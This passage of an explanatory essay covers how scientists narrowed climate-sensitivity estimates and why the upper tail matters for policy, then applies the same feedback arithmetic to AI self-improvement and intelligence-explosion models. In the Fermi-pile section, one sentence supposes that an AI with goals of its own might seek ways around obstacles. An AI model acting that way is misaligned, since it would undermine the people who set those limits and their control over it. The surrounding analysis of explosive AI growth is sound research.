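The process evidence and the whole-system evidence are each too uncertain to give a narrow range, but combining two independent estimates that agree gives a smaller error than either has alone. Their standard deviations are 0.44 and 0.37, so the combined one is 1/√(1/0.44² + 1/0.37²), or 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 from the full calculation. Adding the whole-system evidence to the process evidence raises the margin from about 3 standard deviations to nearly 5. This lowers the chance of more than 6°C from about 7.5% to about 1%, and the chance of more than 8°C from about 3% to about 0.2%.

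Roe and Baker's formula therefore still holds, and it explains why the tail became so much thinner. Their pessimism about the individual feedbacks was also reasonable, but they were wrong to extend it to climate sensitivity as a whole, which scientists can also estimate without measuring each feedback. Roe moved towards this view in 2011, when he and Armour suggested that progress would probably require combining several estimates.

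The upper end of the range has moved less than the lower end. Sherwood and colleagues wrote that their improvement over the IPCC's 2013 assessment came "almost entirely from bringing up the low end". The top of their robust 66% range is 4.5°C, the same figure Charney's panel gave in 1979.

### Errors that the evidence might share

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the errors are independent. Two thermometers of different types, each with an error of 2°C, give an average with an error of 1.4°C. Reading the same thermometer twice gives no improvement, because it is wrong by the same amount both times. The average of two thermometers from the same manufacturer may have an error between 1.4°C and 2°C.

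The same risk applies to climate sensitivity. If errors in the process evidence and the whole-system evidence were correlated at 0.5, the combined standard deviation would be 0.34 instead of 0.28, and the margin would drop to just under 4. Sherwood and colleagues looked for several possible causes of such correlation.

The lines of evidence may not be fully independent, most obviously because the team used climate models to interpret all of them. Models helped to estimate the feedbacks, the pattern effect and the influence of the ice sheets. Modellers may also have rejected models that did not match the observed warming, in which case the feedbacks in the remaining models are not independent of the temperature record. The team tried to limit this problem by checking feedbacks against satellites and fine-scale simulations, and using an estimate of aerosol forcing that did not rely on the observed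 warming. They also argued that the different uses depend on different parts of the models. For example, how clouds respond to global warming has little to do with how ocean currents distribute heat.

They were more concerned about the pattern of ocean warming. They assumed that the eastern Pacific will eventually catch up. If CO2 itself keeps the east relatively cool, contrary to the models, then their estimates of both the low-cloud feedback and the correction to the temperature record are too high. The team tested the effect with a simplified calculation that used only the process evidence and the temperature record. Allowing for the shared error widened the 90% range from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The change is small because the errors that the two lines of evidence do not share are much larger.

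Other errors would partly cancel. For instance, if the team overestimated the effect of aerosols, they would have overestimated the sensitivity from the temperature record but probably underestimated it from the ice age, when the air was dustier. They ignored errors that partly cancel, which if anything makes their range slightly too wide. They could not test for errors that nobody has thought of. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, judged that the range was still large despite progress in combining evidence.

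One shared error turned up later. Sherwood and colleagues corrected the temperature record for the pattern effect but did not correct the evidence from the ice age or the Pliocene, because they had no reliable maps of where those climates had been colder or warmer.

### Lower and higher estimates

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher in Britain, reworked the assessment and estimated a much lower sensitivity, with a median of 2.2°C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. He argues that the prior should follow mathematically from the type of data rather than be chosen by the investigators. He also found that the team's method understated how well high sensitivities fit some of the evidence. Correcting these statistical problems slightly raised the estimate. His lower result came from changing the inputs, including revising the forcing from CO2 and using more recent values for other quantities.

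The dispute is therefore mostly about the inputs. Critics object that Lewis made the CO2 forcing inconsistent with his feedbacks when he multiplied it by 0.85. For a given feedback parameter, a 15% lower forcing means 15% less warming. Lewis (2025) replied in *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* that he had corrected genuine errors, and denied that he had used the historical evidence to rule out a high sensitivity.

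Satellite measurements make a sensitivity near 2°C harder to defend. In 2025 a group led by Gunnar Myhre compared climate models with the measured growth in the Earth's energy imbalance since 2001. Models with a low sensitivity, especially below 2.5°C, failed to reproduce the observed changes in absorbed sunlight and outgoing infrared. A model can fail this test for other reasons, such as errors in its aerosols, and two decades is a short record, but the low-sensitivity models did badly as a group.

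Other researchers have argued for a higher sensitivity because of new temperature reconstructions. James Hansen, whose simulations Charney's panel had used, led a group that estimated 4.8°C in 2023, based largely on evidence that the ice age was colder than scientists had thought. A new reconstruction of the Pliocene also suggested a sensitivity of 4.8°C, because it showed that period as about 4°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate instead of 3°C.

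### Pattern effects in past climates

These higher estimates used the average temperatures from the new reconstructions, which combine chemical traces in ocean sediments with climate simulations to map temperatures across the whole sea. In January 2026, *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, by Cooper, Armour and colleagues, also used the maps. Cooper and colleagues fed several versions of the Pliocene map into five atmospheric models and compared the resulting feedbacks with those for the warming expected from doubled CO2.

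In all five models, the feedbacks amplified warming more with the Pliocene pattern. The North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean had warmed especially strongly, which reduced low cloud there. Cooper and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to smaller ice sheets, different vegetation and a different arrangement of land and sea. Doubling CO2 would not cause any of these changes within the next century or so. In the ice age, the ice sheet over North America similarly amplified the cooling. These past climates therefore responded more strongly than today's climate would to CO2 alone.

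The new Pliocene data imply a feedback parameter of about −1.0, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 4°C. Correcting for the pattern effect by subtracting 0.37 changes the parameter to −1.37 and lowers the sensitivity to 2.9°C. In the full calculation, the sensitivity most compatible with the Pliocene fell from 3.7 to 2.7°C.

Cooper and colleagues then put the new temperatures and the corrections for both periods into the 2020 calculation. The median became 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4°C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. With a uniform prior on warming, the 90% range was 2.3 to 4.6°C. Its upper end was well below 5.7°C, the top of the robust range in 2020.

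The upper end of the range fell mainly because the central estimate fell. Converted in the same way as before, the new 90% range corresponds to a feedback parameter of −1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.27. The standard deviation is the same as in 2020, but the central value is further from zero, so the margin rises from 4.8 to about 5.3 standard deviations.

The result depends on a few uncertain measurements. Sediment data from the Southern Ocean are sparse, and the size of the pattern effect in the Pliocene varies widely between reconstructions (standard deviation 0.32). The corrections for the ice age and the Pliocene also rely on the same atmospheric models and similar reconstruction methods. Cooper and colleagues estimated the correlation between their errors at 0.56, but including it changed the final range by less than 0.1°C.

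They also did not update the cloud evidence from 2020. The stronger cloud feedback that Wilson Kemsley and colleagues found in 2026 would push the estimate back up, and the weaker one from Zhou and colleagues would lower it further. The correction assumes the ice sheets stay largely in place. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the pattern of ocean warming could shift towards that of the Pliocene, and some of the same amplifying feedbacks could return on longer timescales.

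## How soon would the upper tail be felt, and does it matter for decisions?

Warming of 8°C from doubled CO2 would take many centuries, because a very sensitive climate also takes longer to reach its final temperature. Economists and climate scientists disagree about whether this delay makes the upper tail unimportant for decisions today.

### Why a sensitive climate is slow

When CO2 doubles, the planet gains about 3.9 watts per square metre however strong the feedbacks are, because feedbacks respond only to warming that has already happened. Sensitive and insensitive climates therefore warm at the same rate at first. Warming soon stops if feedbacks are weak, because each degree removes a large part of the energy imbalance. When feedbacks are strong, each degree removes only a little of it, so the ocean has to absorb heat for much longer before balance returns.

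The simplest model treats the ocean as a single well-mixed layer. If C is its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm each square metre by 1°C, and S is the climate sensitivity, then

response time = C × S / 3.93.

The response time is how long the surface takes to complete 63% of its eventual warming. Doubling the sensitivity doubles the response time. *Tall tales and fat tails* (Calel, Stainforth and Dietz, 2013) cites a 95% range for the heat capacity of 0.2 to 1.7 billion joules per square metre per degree, based on twentieth-century observations. With a heat capacity of 1.2 billion, the response time is 29 years for a sensitivity of 3°C and 58 years for 6°C.

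In the real ocean, heat keeps spreading downwards, so the amount of water that has to warm grows with time. Heat diffuses to a depth proportional to the square root of the elapsed time, and the heat capacity C grows in the same way. Replacing C with √t in the formula makes the response time t proportional to √t × S, so √t is proportional to S, and t to S squared. Doubling the sensitivity therefore quadruples the response time. In Hansen's 1984 paper, the ocean's upper layer alone responds in about 15 years, but with deeper water included and a gain of 3 to 4, the surface takes about a century.

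The table compares the two models after a sudden doubling of CO2. The diffusion columns assume a response time of 100 years for a sensitivity of 3°C, which implies 400 years for 6°C.

| Years after doubling | One layer, S = 3°C | One layer, S = 6°C | Diffusion, S = 3°C | Diffusion, S = 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 1.2°C | 1.5°C |
| 50 | 2.5°C | 3.5°C | 1.6°C | 2.1°C |
| 100 | 2.9°C | 4.9°C | 1.9°C | 2.7°C |
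| 200 | 3.0°C | 5.8°C | 2.2°C | 3.2°C |
| 400 | 3.0°C | 6.0°C | 2.4°C | 3.8°C |

With diffusion, the two worlds differ by only half a degree after 50 years, although they will end up 3°C apart.

### How long the tail takes to appear

Baker and Roe (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, describe the ocean's uptake of heat as a temporary negative feedback. Heat that goes into the deep ocean does not warm the surface, so the uptake acts like a lower f while it lasts. This keeps the climate away from the threshold for a long time, even if the lasting feedbacks are strong.

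The same diffusion model shows the effect on Roe and Baker's example from 2007.

| Position in the estimate of f | f | Warming after 100 years | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below | 0.39 | 1.4°C | 2.0°C |
| One below | 0.52 | 1.7°C | 2.5°C |
| Centre | 0.65 | 2.0°C | 3.4°C |
| One above | 0.78 | 2.6°C | 5.5°C |
| Two above | 0.91 | 3.4°C | 13.3°C |

After a century, warming in the top and bottom rows differs by about 2°C, compared with more than 11°C eventually. Even with an f of 1, where the eventual warming has no limit, the surface would have warmed by only 4.2°C by then, because the ocean cannot warm faster than energy reaches it. For the same reason, the distribution of warming at any finite date does not strictly have a power-law tail. This protection depends on the ocean's large heat capacity. AI research may be a feedback loop with less inertia, in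 which case it would have less protection.

In 2013, Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman used a fuller model that included rising deep water as well as diffusion. They found that low-sensitivity climates settle within decades or a century, while those at the high end take thousands of years. With an f of 1.04, three standard deviations above the centre, doubling CO2 takes about 250 years to warm the surface by 6°C.

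People could still cause very large warming this century by adding much more CO2. In Roe and Bauman's business-as-usual scenario, the forcing reaches about 8 watts per square metre by 2100, twice the forcing from doubled CO2. The median warming is 4°C, with a three-standard-deviation range of roughly 3 to 8°C. The range is wide but not very lopsided, and the size of the forcing accounts for most of the warming.

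### If the ocean takes up heat more slowly

Calel and colleagues objected that the heat capacity is also uncertain, and that a low value makes the warming come sooner. In the one-layer model, a world with a 6°C sensitivity would warm by 4.9°C after 50 years, instead of 3.5°C, if the heat capacity were halved to 0.6 billion joules.

They tested what this means for policy with DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. Its standard settings imply a heat capacity of 1.8 billion joules, above the top of the observed range. They gave the sensitivity a 25% chance of exceeding 4.5°C and spread that 25% in three ways, leaving the rest of the curve unchanged. Then they simulated 400 years and calculated the value of keeping CO2 below 500 parts per million, as a percentage gain in consumption.

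The results also depend on the damage function, which converts warming into economic loss. Nordhaus's function implies a loss of 17% of world output at 10°C of warming, and less than 50% even at 20°C. Calel and colleagues also tried a function that is similar at low levels of warming but much steeper at high ones.

| Tail above 4.5°C | Nordhaus's damages | Steep damages | Steep damages, heat capacity of 1.2 billion |
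|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal (thinnest) | 0.31% | 0.47% | 0.80% |
| From climateprediction.net | 0.34% | 0.75% | 1,996% |
| Roe and Baker (fattest) | 0.35% | 76.7% | 438,800% |

The largest figures are unrealistic estimates of the policy's value because a few runs determine the average. In those runs, warming destroys almost all consumption, which the standard welfare formula treats as a nearly unlimited loss. The table is still good evidence that the upper tail can determine the result when damages rise steeply with warming, and that a lower heat capacity makes this more likely.

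Calel and colleagues varied heat capacity and climate sensitivity separately. Roe and Bauman paired each high sensitivity with a weak past forcing, so that every simulated climate reproduced the warming observed so far. When Roe and Bauman dropped this pairing and ignored the heat still flowing into the deep ocean, high temperatures arrived decades earlier. Some of the fast, extreme warming in economic models may therefore come from combinations of parameter values that the temperature record makes unlikely.

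Roe and Bauman also calculated the largest share of consumption worth giving up to avoid climate damage. For a single doubling of CO2, it was less than 1%, even with steep damages. They assumed that consumption grows by 2% a year, which would make people 141 times as rich in 250 years as they are today. Extreme warming would reduce that to 66 times, but their calculation gives less weight to losses by richer people, so this loss counts for little.

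In the business-as-usual scenario, the share was 0.3% with mild damages and about 40% with steep ones. Roe and Bauman concluded that uncertainty about growth and damages matters more than the tail of climate sensitivity. But the median loss never exceeded about 10% of consumption, so most of the 40% came from the hotter outcomes.

### Calling off the quest

*Science* published Roe and Baker's 2007 paper alongside "Call off the quest", an article by Myles Allen and Dave Frame of Oxford University. According to the university's summary, *Exactly how sensitive is our climate?* (2007), Allen and Frame doubted that anyone could find an upper bound on climate sensitivity. They argued that a world 4°C warmer would differ so much from today's that scientists could hardly predict where the warming would stop, and that any limit would rest on untestable assumptions.

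Allen and Frame also thought policymakers could manage without an upper bound on climate sensitivity. People could confirm a sensitivity of 5°C only by holding greenhouse gas concentrations constant for centuries, which no sensible society would do while temperatures kept climbing. Later generations would lower their targets as they saw the warming, and Allen said they "probably won't care about how sensitive our climate is". Allen and Frame thought the real danger was fixing a target concentration too early and then sticking to it.

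Suppose governments decide to hold CO2 at 450 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialisation. Forcing rises with the logarithm of concentration, so this increase produces 68% of the forcing from a doubling. The eventual warming from CO2 is then 2.1°C if the sensitivity is 3°C, and 4.1°C if it is 6°C. Governments that never revised the target would be taking a large risk that the sensitivity is high. If they could revise it in time, they would need to know much less about the upper tail. Knutti and Hegerl (2008) noted that the lower limit on sensitivity and the rate of warming, both better known than the upper limit, already gave policymakers useful information.

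### Weitzman's objection

Weitzman replied in 2009 that the tail could still dominate the expected damage, which is the average over all outcomes weighted by probability. His distribution of warming has infinite variance, so if damage grows as the square of the warming, the expected damage is infinite too.

Weitzman accepted that such temperatures lie in the remote future and used the one-layer equation to allow for the delay. The result then depends on how heavily people discount the welfare of later generations, and he argued that nobody knows the right rate. At 0.1% a year, harm 500 years away keeps 61% of its weight, and at 2% it keeps less than 0.01%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is about 30%, almost all of it from the lower rate. Weitzman proved that the expected damage remains infinite despite the discounting if the probability of rates close to zero has a particular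 mathematical form, even if that probability is small.

His proof also assumes that warming harms things that wealth cannot easily replace, such as health and biodiversity. In one example, warming reaches 4°C in 150 years, while consumption grows by 2% a year. Avoiding that warming is worth 7.5% of today's consumption if it harms such things, but only 0.4% if it mainly reduces people's consumption.

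Weitzman admitted that he had "somewhat rigged" the model and did not take the infinity literally. Capping the temperature or the time horizon removes the infinity, but the answer can then be a very large number that depends on the cap.

Weitzman's disagreement with Allen and Frame is largely about whether people can correct course. Allen and Frame assume that the warming will become apparent early enough and that policymakers can then limit the concentration of CO2. Weitzman assumed that greenhouse gases would stay at or above double their pre-industrial level whatever people learned, an assumption he called extreme and perhaps unrealistic. He made it because CO2 lasts so long. By his figures, about 35% of what people add remains in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years.

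The example of 450 parts per million shows how hard the correction could be. If the sensitivity turned out to be 6°C, keeping the eventual warming from CO2 to 2.1°C would require about 355 parts per million, less than the 385 already in the air when Weitzman wrote. The concentration would have to fall by nearly 100 parts per million from 450, so changing the pace of emissions cuts on the way to 450 would not be enough.

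Observed warming would also give only a weak warning of high sensitivity. In *Climate Response Times*, Hansen, Russell and colleagues (1985) wrote that with a sensitivity of 3°C or more, most of the warming from gases already added had probably not yet occurred, which called a "wait and see" policy into question. Tom Wigley and Michael Schlesinger showed in *Analytical solution for the effect of increasing CO2 on global mean temperature* (1985) that a century of observed warming was compatible with a wide range of sensitivities.

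Allen and Frame are right that governments can respond to warming without knowing the sensitivity. But their strategy is least reliable if the sensitivity is high, because much of the warming is still to come when the signal becomes clear. Even a rough estimate of the tail therefore helps governments decide how much to cut emissions before then.

### The tail in US regulation

US regulators can use the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from one additional tonne of CO2, to assess rules that affect emissions. In 2010 a federal working group estimated it with DICE and two similar models, PAGE and FUND. All three required a probability curve for climate sensitivity, so the group had to quantify the upper tail.

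The group fitted four curves to the IPCC's 2007 assessment, each with a median of 3°C, two thirds of the probability between 2 and 4.5°C, and no values below 0 or above 10°C. It chose Roe and Baker's curve because only that one was derived from a theory of how the climate responds, and because its tail best matched the IPCC's statement that values well above 4.5°C "still cannot be excluded". The curve's 95th percentile was 7.1°C, close to the average of 7.2°C in 21 earlier studies. The other three curves gave 5.2 to 6.0°C.

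These percentiles correspond to a bell curve for f centred on 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.18, wider than Roe and Baker's 0.13. The cut-off at 10°C then removed about 8% of the probability. The fit also depended on the group's reading of the IPCC's phrase "most likely value" as the median. If the group had used the peak of the curve instead, the 95th percentile would have been 8.6°C.

The working group's central estimate was $21 per tonne for emissions in 2010. The group gave regulators four values: the averages at discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5%, and the 95th percentile at 3%. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) said it included the 95th percentile to represent higher-than-expected impacts in the tail. Its 2016 revision left the 2010 methods unchanged.

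The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the simple climate components of the three older models with FaIR, a compact climate model that the National Academies had recommended. FaIR calculates greenhouse gas concentrations and temperatures from emissions, so the analysis follows the warming over time. The agency ran its calculation many times, varying uncertain inputs, including those for economic growth, emissions and the climate. The resulting estimates of harm still had long upper tails.

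The agency also lowered its near-term discount rates to 1.5, 2 and 2.5%, and let them decline over time. Lower rates give much more weight to the damage from slow warming. At a constant discount rate of 5%, damage of $1,000 in 200 years is worth 6 cents today, compared with $2.71 at a constant 3% and $19 at a constant 2%.

In February 2026, the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, according to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. The repeal also ended greenhouse gas standards for cars, a type of rule for which regulators had used the social cost of carbon.

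## Does AI progress follow the same arithmetic?

AI progress follows the same arithmetic up to a threshold. In the standard economic model of research, AI that helps to improve AI multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − F). The loop strength, F, is how much of a proportional gain in AI comes back as a further gain through AI's contribution to research. It corresponds to the feedback factor f in climate. The threshold is F = 1. Roe and Baker treated an f above 1 as unphysical, but an F above 1 is roughly what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

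No published work appears to apply Roe and Baker's argument to AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) comes close, listing feedback loops and tail risks among the properties that make AI hard to govern. The idea that an error in F produces a long upper tail for AI is an inference from the shared form of the equations, and the AI probabilities below are illustrations.

### Good's argument and the Chicago pile

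The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Whether the explosion follows depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran at the University of Chicago in December 1942, in a large pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to.

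Fermi raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. As long as k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off, as the climate formula also describes. If the uranium supplies a steady trickle of neutrons, the total settles at the trickle multiplied by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 times the trickle when k is 0.9 and 100 times when k is 0.99. Then Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised k to 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

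The doubling took as long as two minutes only because some of the neutrons were delayed. About 0.6% of them come from the later decay of fission products, and without these k would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it yields, and the same is true of AI research.

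Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend to argue by analogy. He also noted that uranium bricks don't push the rod back out, whereas an AI system with goals of its own might look for ways around an obstacle.

### The research equation

Most economic models of the AI loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

For AI, A is usually software efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

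Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If effort stays constant while A rises, growth slows. For growth to hold steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that cumulative effort counts all the work so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people.

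Now let AI do some of the research. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency adds s% to total research effort, on top of the growth in researchers and computing power. If g is the growth rate of efficiency, then

g = r × (outside growth + s × g), so g = (r × outside growth) / (1 − r × s).

The numerator is the growth rate without the loop, and r × s is the loop strength F. The algebra is the same as for T = 1.2 + fT.

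| Loop strength F | Long-run growth, compared with no loop | Efficiency after 3 years, if it would double every year without the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 64 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 33,000 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 1 billion times |

The last column assumes that growth runs at its long-run rate from the start.

The loop multiplies growth from outside it, just as climate feedback multiplies a forcing. If companies stopped adding researchers and computing power, long-run growth would fall to zero for any F below 1.

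In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) obtain the same product after splitting s into two parts: how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient, and how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. They show why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Even if AI can do all the research, F stays below 1 if ideas get harder to find fast enough, or if the loop depends on an input that runs short.

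Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same threshold differently. His reproduction number is the boost that a gain in AI gives to research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In his basic model, spending more on research speeds up both effects equally, so the reproduction number doesn't change. Fast progress is therefore not in itself evidence that AI research is close to the threshold, and a feedback loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary progress.

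### Several loops at once

AI progress also depends on chips, and better AI can help design and make them. Climate feedbacks can be added together because they all respond to the same temperature. But software and chips improve at different rates, and progress in each speeds up the other, so a single number can't describe their combined feedback.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They replace F with a matrix M, a table whose entries measure how strongly progress in each sector responds to the level of technology in every other. The gain becomes (I − M)⁻¹, where I is the matrix counterpart of the number 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, growth accelerates on its own if the largest eigenvalue of M exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which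 an improvement grows in one pass through the network, once it has spread across the sectors in stable proportions.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that software and chips would each improve by 10% a year without any feedback. Each percentage point of growth in software adds 0.5 points to software's own growth, and each point in chips adds 0.2 points to chips' own growth. If neither sector affected the other, software would grow at 20% a year and chips at 12.5%. If each point of growth in either sector also adds 0.4 points to the other, software grows at 50% and chips at 37.5%. If that 0.4 rises above about 0.63, growth has no steady rate, even though each sector's feedback on itself is still well below the threshold of 1. Burtsev finds the same for competing laboratories. If they learn enough from one another, they can be above the threshold jointly while each is below it.

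Money creates another loop, because higher revenue from AI pays for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that the automation needed to double growth is well over half of the automation needed for an explosion. Waiting for growth to double before taking an explosion seriously would therefore mean waiting until most of that automation was in place. The formula for a single loop makes the finding less surprising. Growth doubles at F = 0.5, which is halfway to the threshold of F = 1 if F rises in proportion to automation. If the loop runs through two steps that AI must automate, such as chip design and software research, F rises with the square of automation, and growth doubles at 71% of the automation needed to reach the threshold.

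Errors in estimating the separate loops are also likely to point the same way. For example, if extra intelligence helps research very little, all the loops are weak. Three independent errors of 0.1 add up to 0.17, but they add up to 0.3 if they always move together. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that this correlation makes both extremes, very fast acceleration and none, more plausible. In the climate models that Huybers examined, by contrast, the feedbacks tended to offset each other.

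### Where the comparison with climate fails

The AI formula gives a growth rate instead of a final level, so the level of technology reached depends on how long that rate lasts. In the table above, raising F from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the growth rate, but it multiplies the efficiency reached after three years by a further factor of 33,000.

This makes the formal tail much fatter. If F follows a bell curve and we ignore values of 1 or more, then far out in the tail, doubling the growth rate halves the chance of exceeding it. Doubling the growth rate also squares the factor by which efficiency improves over a given time. The chance of a millionfold gain would therefore be half that of a thousandfold gain, and the chance of a trillionfold gain half of that again. No physical technology could follow such a curve for long, so in practice the size of the gain depends on where the growth stops.

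Growth above the threshold also can't be ruled out. Suppose AI does all the software research, computing power stays fixed, and λ is 1. If r is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% longer than the one before, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the equation gives infinite efficiency after a little over nine years.

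Human population growth was once a feedback loop above the threshold. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it. Davidson and colleagues list the successive doubling times of the world's population, starting from about 200 million in the year 0, as 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed, as growth of this kind always must eventually.

The most important difference for the upper tail is that F rises as AI takes over more of the research, whereas the central estimate of f in climate changes when scientists learn something. Because F is r × s, the error in F grows as F does. The next table assumes that r is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which are round numbers for illustration, not real estimates.

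| AI's contribution to research (s) | F and its error | Growth at the central F | Margin to the threshold | Chance that growth is more than 5 times as fast | Chance that F is 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 1.4 times | 7.8 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 2 times | 3.3 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 ± 0.21 | 3.3 times | 1.4 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 ± 0.27 | 10 times | 0.4 | 64% | 36% |

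The fifth column counts cases with F of 1 or more as faster than five times.

Thirteen years of climate research raised the margin from 2.7 to 4.8. For AI, the margin falls from 3.3 to 1.4 as s rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even though the error in r stays at 0.3. To keep the margin at 3.3, researchers would have to cut that error to 0.13 by the time s reaches 0.7.

The AI loop probably also has less inertia than the climate, where the ocean delays the worst outcomes. In the research equation, with λ at 1 and outside effort doubling every year, growth takes about three years to get 90% of the way to its new rate if the loop doubles growth, and about six if the loop multiplies it by ten. In the one-layer model of the ocean, raising the gain from 2 to 10 would make the response take five times as long. But the research equation assumes that a better AI improves research as soon as it exists, and real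 systems take time to train and test.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and argues that most models have neglected it. When r is above 1, the research equation produces a vertical asymptote, a date by which AI exceeds every finite level. Ord shows that this asymptote depends on treating the loop as continuous.

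He illustrates the problem with a microphone near a loudspeaker. The sound takes time to travel between them, so the howl grows in steps, though it seems to swell smoothly. If they are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second. In AI research, each step may take months or years.

Suppose each round of AI progress takes six months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. If the same rule applied continuously, the level would reach infinity by the end of the first six months. With fixed steps, the level is always finite because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

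The loop can reach infinity by a certain date only if it completes infinitely many rounds by then. Ord cites a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs doing this work then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

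Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and gains that add up to more than any limit. Exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if every round multiplies AI's level A by 2^A. The total time is finite if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, and gains as small as 1/n per round are then enough.

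The standard equation leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern held for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, compared with threefold at a steady 10%. In continuous models such growth requires a very particular equation, but with discrete rounds it occurs whenever the gains increase more than in proportion to A and the generation time can't shrink to zero.

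Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI replaces slow human steps, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and later level off.

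In Burtsev's model, a small lead in a loop with reproduction number R and a delay of τ years cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ per year, however much effort goes into research. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead would take at least ten months to double.

When the loop is below the threshold, a fixed delay does not weaken it. Research effort that follows AI's progress six months late still grows at the same rate in the long run, so the multiplier remains 1/(1 − F). Ord's argument mainly affects the far end of the tail, where it removes the infinity. As he says, it is much less reassuring about very fast growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

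### Bottlenecks

Jones, whose equation most of these models use, expects much slower change. He argues that production and research consist of tasks that depend on one another like the links of a chain, so a single weak link can make the whole effort fail, as with the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The vast majority of such links must be automated before growth accelerates.

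A simple example shows how a weak link affects F. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of work done by AI and 10 by people. If AI becomes 10 times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI becomes 100 times as fast, it takes 10.9 days, and no increase in AI speed can bring it below 10. The benefit of speeding up AI further depends on AI's share of the project's time, which is s in the earlier formula. That share falls from 90% to 47% and then to 8%.

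With r at 1.5, F starts at 1.35, above the threshold of 1. Once AI is 4.5 times as fast as at the start, F drops below 1 and the loop can no longer sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

If people's part of the project took one day instead of ten, the acceleration would last until AI was about 50 times as fast. If AI did everything, the acceleration would not stop for this reason. Every task that AI takes over lets the acceleration continue for longer, so a weak link cuts off the tail only while it remains a weak link.

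*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy on this idea and fits it to US data. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), the results suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Even on these figures, weak links delay the explosion but do not rule it out.

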